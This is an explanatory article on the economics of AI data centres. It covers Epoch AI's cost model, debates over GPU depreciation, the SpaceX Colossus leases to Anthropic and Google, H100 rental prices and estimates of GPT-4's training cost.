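The yearly cost of $8.5 billion, spread over the 486,000 GPUs in 6,750 racks, comes to $2.00 per GPU-hour if the GPUs are always in use and $2.85 if they are in use 70% of the time.

An earlier version by Michael gave a higher figure, $10.8 million per megawatt, for a 100-megawatt site with DGX H100 servers, Nvidia's own eight-GPU machines. The fall more likely comes from updated prices and the larger site, both of which Epoch AI lists among its changes. Cheaper hardware probably isn't the cause, since at SemiAnalysis's prices, including storage and networking, a GB200 rack costs about $30,000 per kilowatt and an H100 server about $24,500.

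### The electricity bill

Electricity gets more public attention than any other cost of AI, and it is the easiest part of the model to check:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh = $591 million a year

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the PUE of 1.14 is the 2023 average for AI sites in a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, which put American data centres in general at 1.43. The 0.71 is the share of rated power that the equipment draws on average. The electricity price is an average of state industrial rates, weighted by the number of data-centre projects in each state.

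None of these inputs could change the total much. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the average load above 80% for AI training and at 50% to 60% for ordinary cloud computing. An average load of 50% to 85% gives a yearly electricity bill of $0.42 billion to $0.71 billion.

Bernstein estimates electricity at $1.3 billion a year, more than twice Epoch AI's figure, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein assumed a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 80% above Epoch AI's, and its total matches the cost of running a full gigawatt every hour of the year at that price. Putting $1.31 billion into Epoch AI's model raises electricity's share of the yearly cost only to 14%.

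The model leaves out sites that generate their own power, as some of the largest do to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI says generating power on site would probably raise construction costs and could also change the cost of energy.

### How long the equipment lasts

The service life of the computing equipment affects the yearly cost far more than electricity does. Epoch AI estimates that cost at about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The hand calculation, at a 7% interest rate, gives $12.4 billion and $7.3 billion. Shortening the life to three years adds about $3.7 billion a year, more than six times the electricity bill.

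Investors also disagree about how long servers last, because the assumed life affects the profits that cloud companies report. The companies deduct a share of a server's price each year as depreciation, so assuming a longer life raises their current profits. Most large cloud companies assume about six years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, considers this too long and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For a one-gigawatt data centre, shortening the assumed life of $26 billion of equipment from six years to three raises annual depreciation from $4.3 billion to $8.7 billion.

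The evidence that chips physically last is strong. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google's cloud kept Nvidia's P100 in service until nine years after its launch and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though both chips still worked. Zeoli also corrects the popular claim that 9% of GPUs fail each year, which comes from the Meta training run with 419 failures. Of those, 220 involved a GPU or its memory, and most of these needed only a restart. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100 GPUs a year and 0.82% of H100s. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, but even a rate several times higher would leave most chips working after six years.

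A chip can keep working long after it has stopped earning much, which Burry's critics sometimes overlook. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered Burry in November by saying that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal, who reconstructed the makeup of Meta's chip fleet from public data, replies that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable. Owners of sites with a fixed power supply also have a reason to remove working chips, because each old rack takes up electricity that a more efficient one could use. For this reason, one estimate of data-centre costs in China and the United States assumed a three-year useful life, while conceding that the chips can last much longer.

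Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early in its life. The capital recovery factor, with its equal yearly payments, ignores this. The formula can be adjusted. If the value of an hour on the chip falls by a fraction g each year, the first year's charge per dollar of capital is

(r + g) / (1 − ((1 − g) / (1 + r))^n)

With a 7% interest rate, a five-year life and an annual charge that falls 20% a year, which is a guess, the charge is 35% of the purchase price in the first year and 14% in the fifth. The computing equipment costs $9.2 billion in its first year and $3.8 billion in its last, compared with a constant $6.2 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. An estimate of what it costs to train a model on brand-new chips should use a figure closer to the $9.2 billion.

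*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that lenders to CoreWeave, a large neocloud, accepted a six-year life for its servers. The loan terms depreciate the servers evenly over six years and assume no resale value. They also forbid CoreWeave to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business, so the value of an old GPU depends on the rent it earns after its first contract ends. Those rental prices will be better evidence of a GPU's useful life than failure rates.

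Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, objects to how American accounting rules handle the six-year estimates, but doesn't think the estimates themselves are unreasonable. When a company changes its estimate, it leaves past years alone and spreads the remaining value over the new remaining life. Suppose a company buys $26 billion of equipment with a four-year life and extends it to six years after the third. It then deducts the remaining $6.5 billion over three years, at $2.2 billion a year, half of the $4.3 billion it would have charged with a six-year life from the start. Its profits look better than either estimate would justify. The rules also don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even if some wear out sooner than others.

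Five years is a defensible middle value for the life of an AI chip in a cost model. The physical evidence shows that chips can last longer than three years, but there is much less evidence on what a five-year-old chip can earn.

### Why the estimates per gigawatt disagree

Published estimates of what it costs to build a gigawatt differ by more than a factor of two.

| Who | Chips | What the gigawatt measures | Cost per gigawatt |
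|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GB200 | All power entering the site | About $30 billion |
| Bernstein | GB200 | Probably all power entering the site | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI | GB200 | Computing equipment only | $38 billion |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | Not stated | Up to $47 billion |
| Nvidia | Probably later generations | Not stated | $50 to $60 billion |
| IBM's chief executive | Not stated | Not stated | $80 billion |

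Part of the spread comes from differences in what the gigawatt measures. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in a GB200 site draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, that all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and that the whole site draws up to 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. At these ratios, only about 410 megawatts of a gigawatt from the grid reaches the GPUs. The 1.4 applies to the hottest and busiest hours, which determine how much power a site must have available. The electricity bill instead uses a yearly average of 1.14 for the ratio of site power to computing power.

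Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in November 2025 and now estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Dividing the earlier figure by 1.14 converts it to the newer definition and gives $38.6 billion, so most of the drop comes from the change in definition.

Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion is also consistent with a one-gigawatt site. At $5.9 million per rack, it would cover about 5,930 racks, or 169 kilowatts for each. That is 14% more than the 148 kilowatts of computing equipment per rack, which is about right for cooling and losses in an efficient building. Converted on the same basis, Epoch AI's $38 billion becomes $33 billion, so the two models of the same hardware agree to within about 5%, although Bernstein attributes a larger share of the cost to the building. It attributes 39% to GPUs, 13% to networking and nearly a third to mechanical and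 electrical equipment such as generators, transformers and backup batteries. Nvidia's gross profit is about 29% of the cost.

The chip generation explains most of the remaining gap. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. Liu counted 3,557 Vera Rubin racks at $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion of the $47 billion for everything else. Bernstein estimated $20.2 billion for the racks and their networking and $14.8 billion for everything else, so the whole $12 billion difference is in the racks. However, Liu's rack price is the same as Bernstein's high estimate and may come from it. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million per rack, the site would cost about $42 billion.

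By these estimates, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks costs 37% to 60% more than the racks in Bernstein's GB200 site. Epoch AI's database of real sites applies the same cost per watt to every generation, because the trend in chip prices per watt had been almost flat. Its figures for sites that open in 2027 are therefore probably too low.

Nvidia gave its estimate of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt on an earnings call in 2025. Bernstein suggested that the estimate was for later, more expensive hardware generations. If Liu's $47 billion is per gigawatt of total site power, it equals about $54 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, in the middle of Nvidia's range. Broadcom and AMD's figures of $15 to $20 billion per gigawatt cover only what a chip supplier could sell.

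Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave the $80 billion figure on a podcast, and Fortune (2025) reported it as an estimate in today's dollars. According to Business Chief's *IBM CEO*, Krishna said it would cost this much to "fill up" a one-gigawatt site, and that a company building 20 to 30 gigawatts would spend $1.5 trillion. Those numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 20 gigawatts at $80 billion per gigawatt would cost $1.6 trillion. Krishna gave no breakdown. The figure might include replacing the chips, since the building plus two sets of racks at Liu's prices would cost $79 billion, but this is a guess. The $80 billion figure is weak evidence until someone shows what it includes.

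### Checks against real sites

Owners rarely publish what an AI data centre cost. The closest available figure is for Colossus, the Tennessee site that Elon Musk's xAI built in 2024 with 100,000 H100 GPUs. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* cites reports that xAI raised $6 billion to buy the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that 20,840 H100s need 25.9 megawatts of computing equipment, so 100,000 need about 124 megawatts. At Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt, Colossus would have cost $4.7 billion, including the building. The two figures are in the same range, but this is a weak test because xAI may not have spent the amount it raised.

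Epoch AI can test its estimates of a site's size more thoroughly than its estimates of cost. It counts the cooling units in satellite images and works out how much heat they can remove, which gives the power of the equipment inside. For one Google building in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Where the reference values were less certain, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of them. It has made at least one large mistake, first estimating Microsoft's Fairwater site at 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook one type of cooling unit for another.

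Epoch AI estimates that a given power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Because it multiplies power by a fixed cost per gigawatt, any error in power produces the same proportional error in cost. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI used 147. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that is $4.4 billion per building, with a range of $4.2 to $5.7 billion.

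Landlords' prices provide a check on the building costs. McKinsey reports that large customers pay $150 to $200 per kilowatt per month for space in data centres where they install their own servers. That is $1.8 to $2.4 billion a year for a gigawatt. In the hand calculation, the buildings, maintenance, staff, tax and water come to $1.9 billion. The rent typically excludes electricity, as this total does, but includes the landlord's profit, so the cost should be near the bottom of the range.

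### What changes with location

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared a 400-megawatt site in each country over three years. Construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in America, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in America. But American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. ChinaTalk considered Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 of Huawei's own AI chips, and Nvidia's H200, an older GPU that the American government had recently decided to allow into China. The table adds up ChinaTalk's inputs.

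| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Computing speed (petaFLOPS) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
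| Cost per petaFLOPS | $41,700 | $54,500 | $73,400 |

A petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. ChinaTalk estimated the speeds from how fast each system's memory can supply data to its processors, because AI chips usually reach that limit before their peak calculation speed.

The site with Huawei chips costs a third less than the American one but does about half as much computing, so each unit of computing costs 31% more. It does less because each CloudMatrix draws four times as much power as a GB200 rack, and the site can hold only 520 of them. On ChinaTalk's own inputs, a site with H200s costs 76% more per petaFLOPS than the American one, although ChinaTalk concluded that China would get about as much computing per dollar with H200s as the United States. The gap arises mainly because ChinaTalk priced an eight-GPU H200 server at $450,000, while its GB200 price works out to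 $289,000 for eight GPUs. At the lowest H200 price it considered, $322,500, the gap would still be 36%.

The result depends heavily on the price of the American racks. Raising it from ChinaTalk's $2.6 million to SemiAnalysis's $3.1 million shrinks Huawei's disadvantage from 31% to 18%. ChinaTalk also left out most of the networking, so its American site costs $24 billion per gigawatt to build, well below the other estimates.

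China is limited more by how few chips Huawei can make than by cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

McKinsey's comparison leaves out the servers, which makes electricity a much larger share of the cost. McKinsey estimates that running the building, power and cooling costs about $200 per megawatt-hour in eastern China and nearly $380 in London, with electricity prices explaining almost 60% of the gap. In China, utilities make up 55% of the total. Removing the computing equipment from Epoch AI's model has a similar effect, raising electricity's share from 7% to 24%. Leaving out the servers is right for a landlord, but location matters less to a company that also buys the chips, because chips cost about the same everywhere. McKinsey notes that weaker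 chips can cancel out China's cost advantage, since they use more energy for the same work.

Comparisons between other countries also find fairly small differences. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* used a 100-megawatt model that preceded Epoch AI's and estimated that total costs were about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The model didn't account for differences in how long a large site waits for a grid connection.

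The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) compared ten countries and found that delays matter more than any difference in cost. A 100-megawatt site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Once fully running, such a site brings in nearly $200 million a month. By comparison, a 50% rise in American electricity costs would reduce the site's lifetime value by $221 million, and losing state tax incentives would reduce it by $338 million. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but ranks below it because its projects take longer.

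## What renting the Colossus data centres costs

Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year is the cost to a company that owns its data centre. Tenants seldom reveal what they pay, but SpaceX and Anthropic both had to describe their Colossus lease when they filed to sell shares in 2026. SpaceX has owned the Colossus sites since it absorbed xAI in February, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is its largest known tenant there.

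### The contracts

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX connected the capacity. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic gets access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus and the newer Colossus II. After three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

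Google signed a similar contract weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and The Next Web reports a capacity of about 110,000 GPUs.

Anthropic's filing in October described a much larger arrangement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared that filing with SpaceX's. Anthropic now has two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month in total once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December. The 90-day notice period remains, but neither company can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

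| | Anthropic, June terms | Google | Anthropic, October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million | About $3.1 billion |
| Runs until | May 2029 | June 2029 | 2029 |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 | Not disclosed |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 | |

The last row is the monthly fee divided by the number of GPUs and by 730, the hours in an average month. Google pays more than twice as much per GPU, probably because it gets newer ones.

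Headlines put the October terms at $120.5 billion, but IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that this is a spending ceiling. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as early as possible, one would end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. By then it would have paid between $12 billion and $19 billion at the full rate from December, plus whatever it paid while the capacity was growing. The firm commitment is therefore closer to a tenth of the headline figure than to all of it.

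### The capacity in megawatts

Neither company has published the power capacity for the 325,000 GPUs. The closest figure covers only the original site, Colossus 1, where Anthropic announced more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.36 kilowatts per GPU.

The 300 megawatts probably covers only the computing equipment, not the whole site. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s. On figures that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published, the computing equipment needs about 1.24 kilowatts per H100, about the same per H200, and about 2.06 per GPU in a GB200 rack. Even if all 220,000 chips were H100s, they would need 273 megawatts before any cooling. If the 300 megawatts included cooling and losses, only about 260 would be left for the computers. If it covers only computing equipment,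 the average is 1.36 kilowatts per chip, which implies about 33,000 GB200 GPUs among the older chips.

The other 105,000 GPUs are presumably in Colossus II, where Anthropic said it would add GB200 capacity during June. At 2.06 kilowatts each, they need 216 megawatts, which brings the total to about 515 megawatts. If they draw only as much as the average chip at Colossus 1, the total is about 440 megawatts.

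| | 515 megawatts | 440 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Rent per megawatt a year | $29 million | $34 million |
| Epoch AI's cost per megawatt a year | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Rent divided by cost | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The lower rent is the better estimate, because it uses what Anthropic said about the chips at Colossus II. Other evidence suggests that this rent is high but believable. The Carnegie Endowment's figure of nearly $200 million a month in revenue for a 100-megawatt site works out to nearly $24 million per megawatt a year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put a year of AI computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt in 2026, so Anthropic is paying about twice the top of that range.

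The October terms are harder to convert into rent per megawatt, because nobody has published a chip count. At June's average price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs, which would need about 1.3 gigawatts, so the rent would be about $29 million per megawatt a year. In June the two Colossus sites together had only about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power, and SpaceX was using some of it to train its Grok models. If the extra $1.85 billion a month instead rents GPUs at Google's price, Anthropic is adding about 221,000 GPUs, and its rent averages about $38 million per megawatt a year. If SpaceX has added nothing since June and Google takes about 230 megawatts, Anthropic has at most 770 megawatts, and its rent is at least $48 million. SpaceX has very likely added capacity, so $48 million is an extreme, and the plausible range is $29 million to about $40 million.

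### How SemiAnalysis gets to dollars per hour

Cloud companies quote prices by the GPU-hour, so comparing costs with market prices requires an hourly figure. SemiAnalysis sells the most widely cited model for calculating one. For each type of accelerator and buyer, the model adds up the costs of the server (including its GPUs and memory), networking, rented data-centre space, electricity and capital, then divides the total by the hours of service.

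SemiAnalysis shares its calculations only with subscribers, but its free articles contain enough to rebuild a rough version for the H100. The table uses the $250,000 all-in price of an eight-GPU server, the 13% interest rate and the hosting cost from Patel and Nishball's 2023 article. Annual maintenance is 3% of the purchase price, as in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

| Item | Calculation | Per GPU-hour |
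|---|---|---|
| Server, storage and networking | $31,250 × 0.284 / 8,760 | $1.01 |
| Hosting | $1,871 × 12 / 8 / 8,760 | $0.32 |
| Maintenance | $31,250 × 0.03 / 8,760 | $0.11 |
| Total | | $1.44 |

SemiAnalysis's own figure for 2025 was $1.42 an hour. The two figures are closer than the method justifies, since the inputs come from different years and SemiAnalysis may have used a lower interest rate and a higher charge elsewhere. The breakdown is more informative than the total, as the purchase price and its financing account for 70% of the hourly cost. At 7% interest, the total falls to $1.30.

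In the second half of the model, the user enters a rental price, how long the customer has agreed to pay it, and any payment in advance. Other settings cover the share of the hardware bought with debt, whether the borrower pays interest in cash or adds it to the loan, and how many years the chips last. SemiAnalysis then calculates the owner's return and the residual value, which is what the chips are worth when the contract ends. The residual value hardly matters for a five-year contract, but it matters a great deal at Colossus because the first contract there guaranteed SpaceX only about six months of rent.

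### Rent against cost

If the estimate of the chip mix is right, the first Anthropic lease covers about 187,000 older GPUs and 138,000 GB200s. The older chips cost $1.42 an hour each and the GB200s $2.00, so the average cost is $1.67 per chip-hour, compared with the $5.27 Anthropic pays.

The lease costs Anthropic $15 billion a year. For the same capacity, the hourly costs add up to $4.7 billion a year, and Epoch AI's cost per megawatt gives $4.4 billion. Both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's hardware prices, but an ordinary error in those prices would be too small to explain the gap with the rent. With a three-year service life instead of five, Epoch AI's model gives $6.7 billion, still less than half the rent.

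SpaceX's actual costs may have been lower than either model's estimate. It told investors that Colossus II cost considerably less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks. Its AI business reported capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $20.4 billion in total, while a gigawatt costs $38 billion in Epoch AI's model. The comparison is loose because the reported spending excludes 2024, when xAI built the first Colossus, and would exclude any equipment that SpaceX leases. The spending may also include hardware that was not yet running.

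At Epoch AI's prices, 515 megawatts would cost $19.6 billion to build and about $0.5 billion a year to run. The rent would cover the total cost in about 16 months, and six months of rent at the full rate would cover 37% of it.

### Where the rest of the rent goes

Some of the difference between $1.67 and $5.27 comes from costs that Epoch AI's model leaves out or sets too low. We can assume, in SpaceX's favour, that every GPU in the lease is a GB200.

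| | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Cost at a 7% return over five years | $2.00 |
| Raising the return to 15.6% | $0.39 |
| Charging for the most valuable year | $0.74 |
| Total | $3.13 |
| Average rent | $5.27 |

The first addition is for financing, because a neocloud pays higher interest than a hyperscaler and its shareholders expect higher returns. The table uses the 15.6% return that Nishball and colleagues assumed. The second addition is the extra first-year charge for a GPU if the value of an hour on it falls by 20% a year. Together they raise the yearly cost per megawatt to about $13 million, which is within Patel's range, but leave $2.14 an hour unexplained.

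Idle time could account for part of the remainder. An owner whose chips are idle for three months a year has to recover the full cost from the other nine, which would raise the figure from $3.13 to $4.17. SpaceX doesn't seem to expect long idle periods. Asked about the Anthropic agreements, it told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was so scarce.

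The short notice period affects the rent in two opposing ways. Anthropic can leave, which should raise the rent, just as hotels charge more per night than landlords because guests can leave. But SpaceX can also evict Anthropic, which should lower it. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computing power back. The clause lets SpaceX reclaim the chips or raise the price, and it lets Anthropic drop them when cheaper supply arrives. It isn't clear which company benefits more.

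Scarcity probably explains most of the $2.14. A cloud company's profit margin can't stay this wide unless tenants lack alternatives, so margin and scarcity are hard to separate. The evidence for a shortage is strong. Google designs its own AI chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres, yet it rented bridge capacity from SpaceX to meet demand for its Gemini business service. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic lists intense competition for computing power among its risks.

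SpaceX also had chips to spare. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. Running a GB200 costs about 21 cents an hour in electricity, staff and upkeep, on Epoch AI's figures. The owner of an existing site has already paid the purchase price, so any rent above that running cost is better than leaving the chip switched off, and the owner could rationally accept far less than the built-up cost. Anthropic paid 25 times the running cost because other customers were waiting.

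Financing limits the supply of data centre capacity as well as adding to its cost. Anthropic warned investors that some of its providers depend on outside lenders, and that capacity could arrive late or cost more if those lenders stop lending. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk runs a competitor to those companies, but if he is even partly right, the lack of credit helps the few owners who can build without such loans. SpaceX expected its share sale in June to raise about $74 billion.

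### Short-term and long-term supply

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November filing, which puts short-term computing at $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the company's spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic said that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" bought under multi-year contracts.

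Anthropic didn't name the provider of its short-term computing. SpaceX reported that a client it called Customer B accounted for 34.5% of its revenue that quarter, or $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic. That amount is so close to Anthropic's short-term computing cost that the computing probably came mostly from Colossus.

The cost figures allow a rough guess at how much "significantly more" is. If a long-term landlord charges between $2.39 and $3.13 for a GB200-hour, the average Colossus rent is 1.7 to 2.2 times as high, and accounting for the older chips in the lease would make the premium larger. On that basis, Anthropic would have paid $2.3 billion to $3.0 billion for the same computing under long contracts, and the other $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion is the premium for getting it immediately. Actual long-term prices could be higher, because long-term suppliers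 also benefit from the shortage.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity, and is paying the higher price for it partly because the cheaper capacity doesn't exist yet. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the buildings and power while Anthropic leases the equipment, mostly chips. The leases run for five years and cost $125.2 billion before interest. Long contracts carry a different risk, because about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments of all kinds either depend on conditions, such as a partner's ability to raise money, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay almost all of that after September 2027, and SpaceX could give notice months before then.

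### H100 rents since 2023

The H100 has the longest price history of any chip in the Colossus lease. Its rental price has varied several-fold, but a fall in the market doesn't change what an owner paid for an H100 server in 2023.

| Date | What the price measures | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon's list price | $12.29 |
| 2023 | Marketplace price during the shortage | About $8 |
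| October 2024 | Lowest resale prices | Under $2 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's list price after a 44% cut | $6.88 |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 |

The rows don't form a single series. Amazon's list price is what a customer pays without negotiating, and large customers pay much less. The marketplace prices for 2023 and 2024 come from Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024), which attributed the collapse in prices to companies reselling GPUs they had reserved but didn't need. The October 2026 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). They differ by 29%, so advertised prices are an unreliable estimate of what customers pay.

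If an owner's cost had stayed at $1.42 an hour, its margin would have been 82% at a rent of $8, less than 29% at the 2024 low, and 48% at $2.74. A cost model built in 2024 would have looked like a good guide to rents, but it would have underestimated rents a year earlier by a factor of more than five. The difference was the number of GPUs available relative to demand, which a component model doesn't include.

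The rise in rental prices since 2024 also bears on the dispute over how long chips last. Burry's argument for a shorter service life requires old GPUs to lose their earning power quickly, but the H100, now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, rents for more than it did at its low. Its rental price would have fallen if the value of a GPU-hour had declined by 20% a year, as the cost calculation above assumed. However, a shortage that raises rental prices for old chips can end. When the 2023 shortage ended, the H100's owners lost most of their margin within about a year.

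Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November. At $9.52 for the GB200s and $2.74 for the older chips, the estimated mix in the first Anthropic lease would average $5.62 an hour, 7% more than Anthropic agreed to pay in May. Google's rate of $11.46 an hour is also close to the November price of a B300. Both leases therefore look ordinarily priced for the market, at a time when renting a new GPU cost four to five times as much as owning one.

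## Estimating the cost of training GPT-4

Estimates of what a finished model cost to train also depend on whether the GPUs are owned or rented. OpenAI has never published the cost of GPT-4, and outside estimates range from $40 million to about $800 million, mostly because the estimators count different things.

Estimates of GPT-4's training cost usually start from the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which uses three methods. The amortised method adds the value the hardware lost during the final training run to the cost of the electricity it used. The cloud method multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price. The development method also counts experiments and the pay of the people who built the model. It needs a list of contributors, so the study applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

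Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated costs for 124 systems from only the amount of computation and the general trend in GPU performance per dollar. The 2024 study priced the chips, servers, network and energy separately, so readers can check each component.

### The reported chips and hours

The chip count for GPT-4 comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. A later SemiAnalysis article put the figure at about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has not confirmed either count.

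Either chip count is plausible given the amount of computation. SemiAnalysis puts the run at 2.15 × 10^25 calculations, and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion a second in the 16-bit format that developers used for training. To finish in 95 days, 25,000 chips would have needed to average 34% of their theoretical peak, and 20,000 chips 42%. BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size that a research collaboration trained on A100s in 2022, reached 48%.

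The calculation below uses 95 days and 25,000 chips, because that number of chips reproduces the $800 million hardware cost that Cottier and colleagues give. Using 20,000 chips would lower the hardware and training-run costs by a fifth.

### Amortised hardware and electricity

The study starts with the price of one A100, $15,000 in 2020. It multiplies that by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network. The result is about $30,600 of hardware per chip, or $766 million for 25,000 chips.

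The study then estimates how much of that value the training run used up, assuming that chips lose value because newer ones do more computation per dollar. Computation per dollar has grown by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 38% (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38). An old chip therefore keeps 72% of its value from one year to the next, and its value halves in a little over two years.

value at start of training = acquisition cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

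cost of the run = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing the chip-hours by 8,760 converts them to chip-years. The last two factors multiply to 0.322, the continuous annual rate at which a chip loses value. The loss over a full year is 28% rather than 32% because the rate applies to the chip's remaining value, which shrinks during the year.

Cottier and colleagues count a GPU as available 90 days after it goes on sale, which for the A100 means August 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 95-day run began in May 2022, when the A100 had been available for 1.75 years.

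| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value per chip in May 2022 | $30,600 / 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 × 95 × 24 | 57 million |
| Value lost during the run | $17,400 × 57 million / 8,760 × 0.322 | $36.5 million |
| Electricity | 57 million × 0.81 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.083 | $3.2 million |
| Total | | $39.7 million |

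In the electricity row, 0.81 kilowatts is one GPU's share of an A100 server's rated power. The study assumes that the equipment draws 75% of its rated power and that a large cloud company's data centre has a PUE of 1.1. The price per kilowatt-hour is the one Epoch AI uses in its data-centre model.

The hand calculation matches the study's $40 million, which works out to 70 cents per chip-hour. The GPUs account for $18 million, the rest of the servers for $12 million, the network for $7 million and electricity for $3 million.

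The result is much smaller than the purchase price because, on the study's assumptions, the $766 million cluster was worth only $436 million by May 2022, and the run used up about 8% of that. GPT-4's cost excludes the $330 million in value lost before the run began. That is fair if the chips had been doing other work since August 2020. If the owner bought them shortly before training started, GPT-4's cost should include the steep early losses of a new machine. Cottier and colleagues list an A100 price of $12,500 for 2022. At that price, a new cluster would have lost $54 million of value during the run, and the total would be $57 million.

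### The depreciation tests

Cottier and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the depreciation rate. The plausible range for the improvement in GPUs is 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The low end reduced the estimated cost of the models in the study by 15% on average, and the high end raised it by 10%. They also tried 0.30, based on a claim that a single GPU had become 1,000 times faster at inference in a decade. That raised the average estimate by 30%.

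| Depreciation rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Average change across the study's models | GPT-4, redone by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −15% | $34 million |
| 0.14 | | $40 million |
| 0.18 | +10% | $43 million |
| 0.30 | +30% | $44 million |

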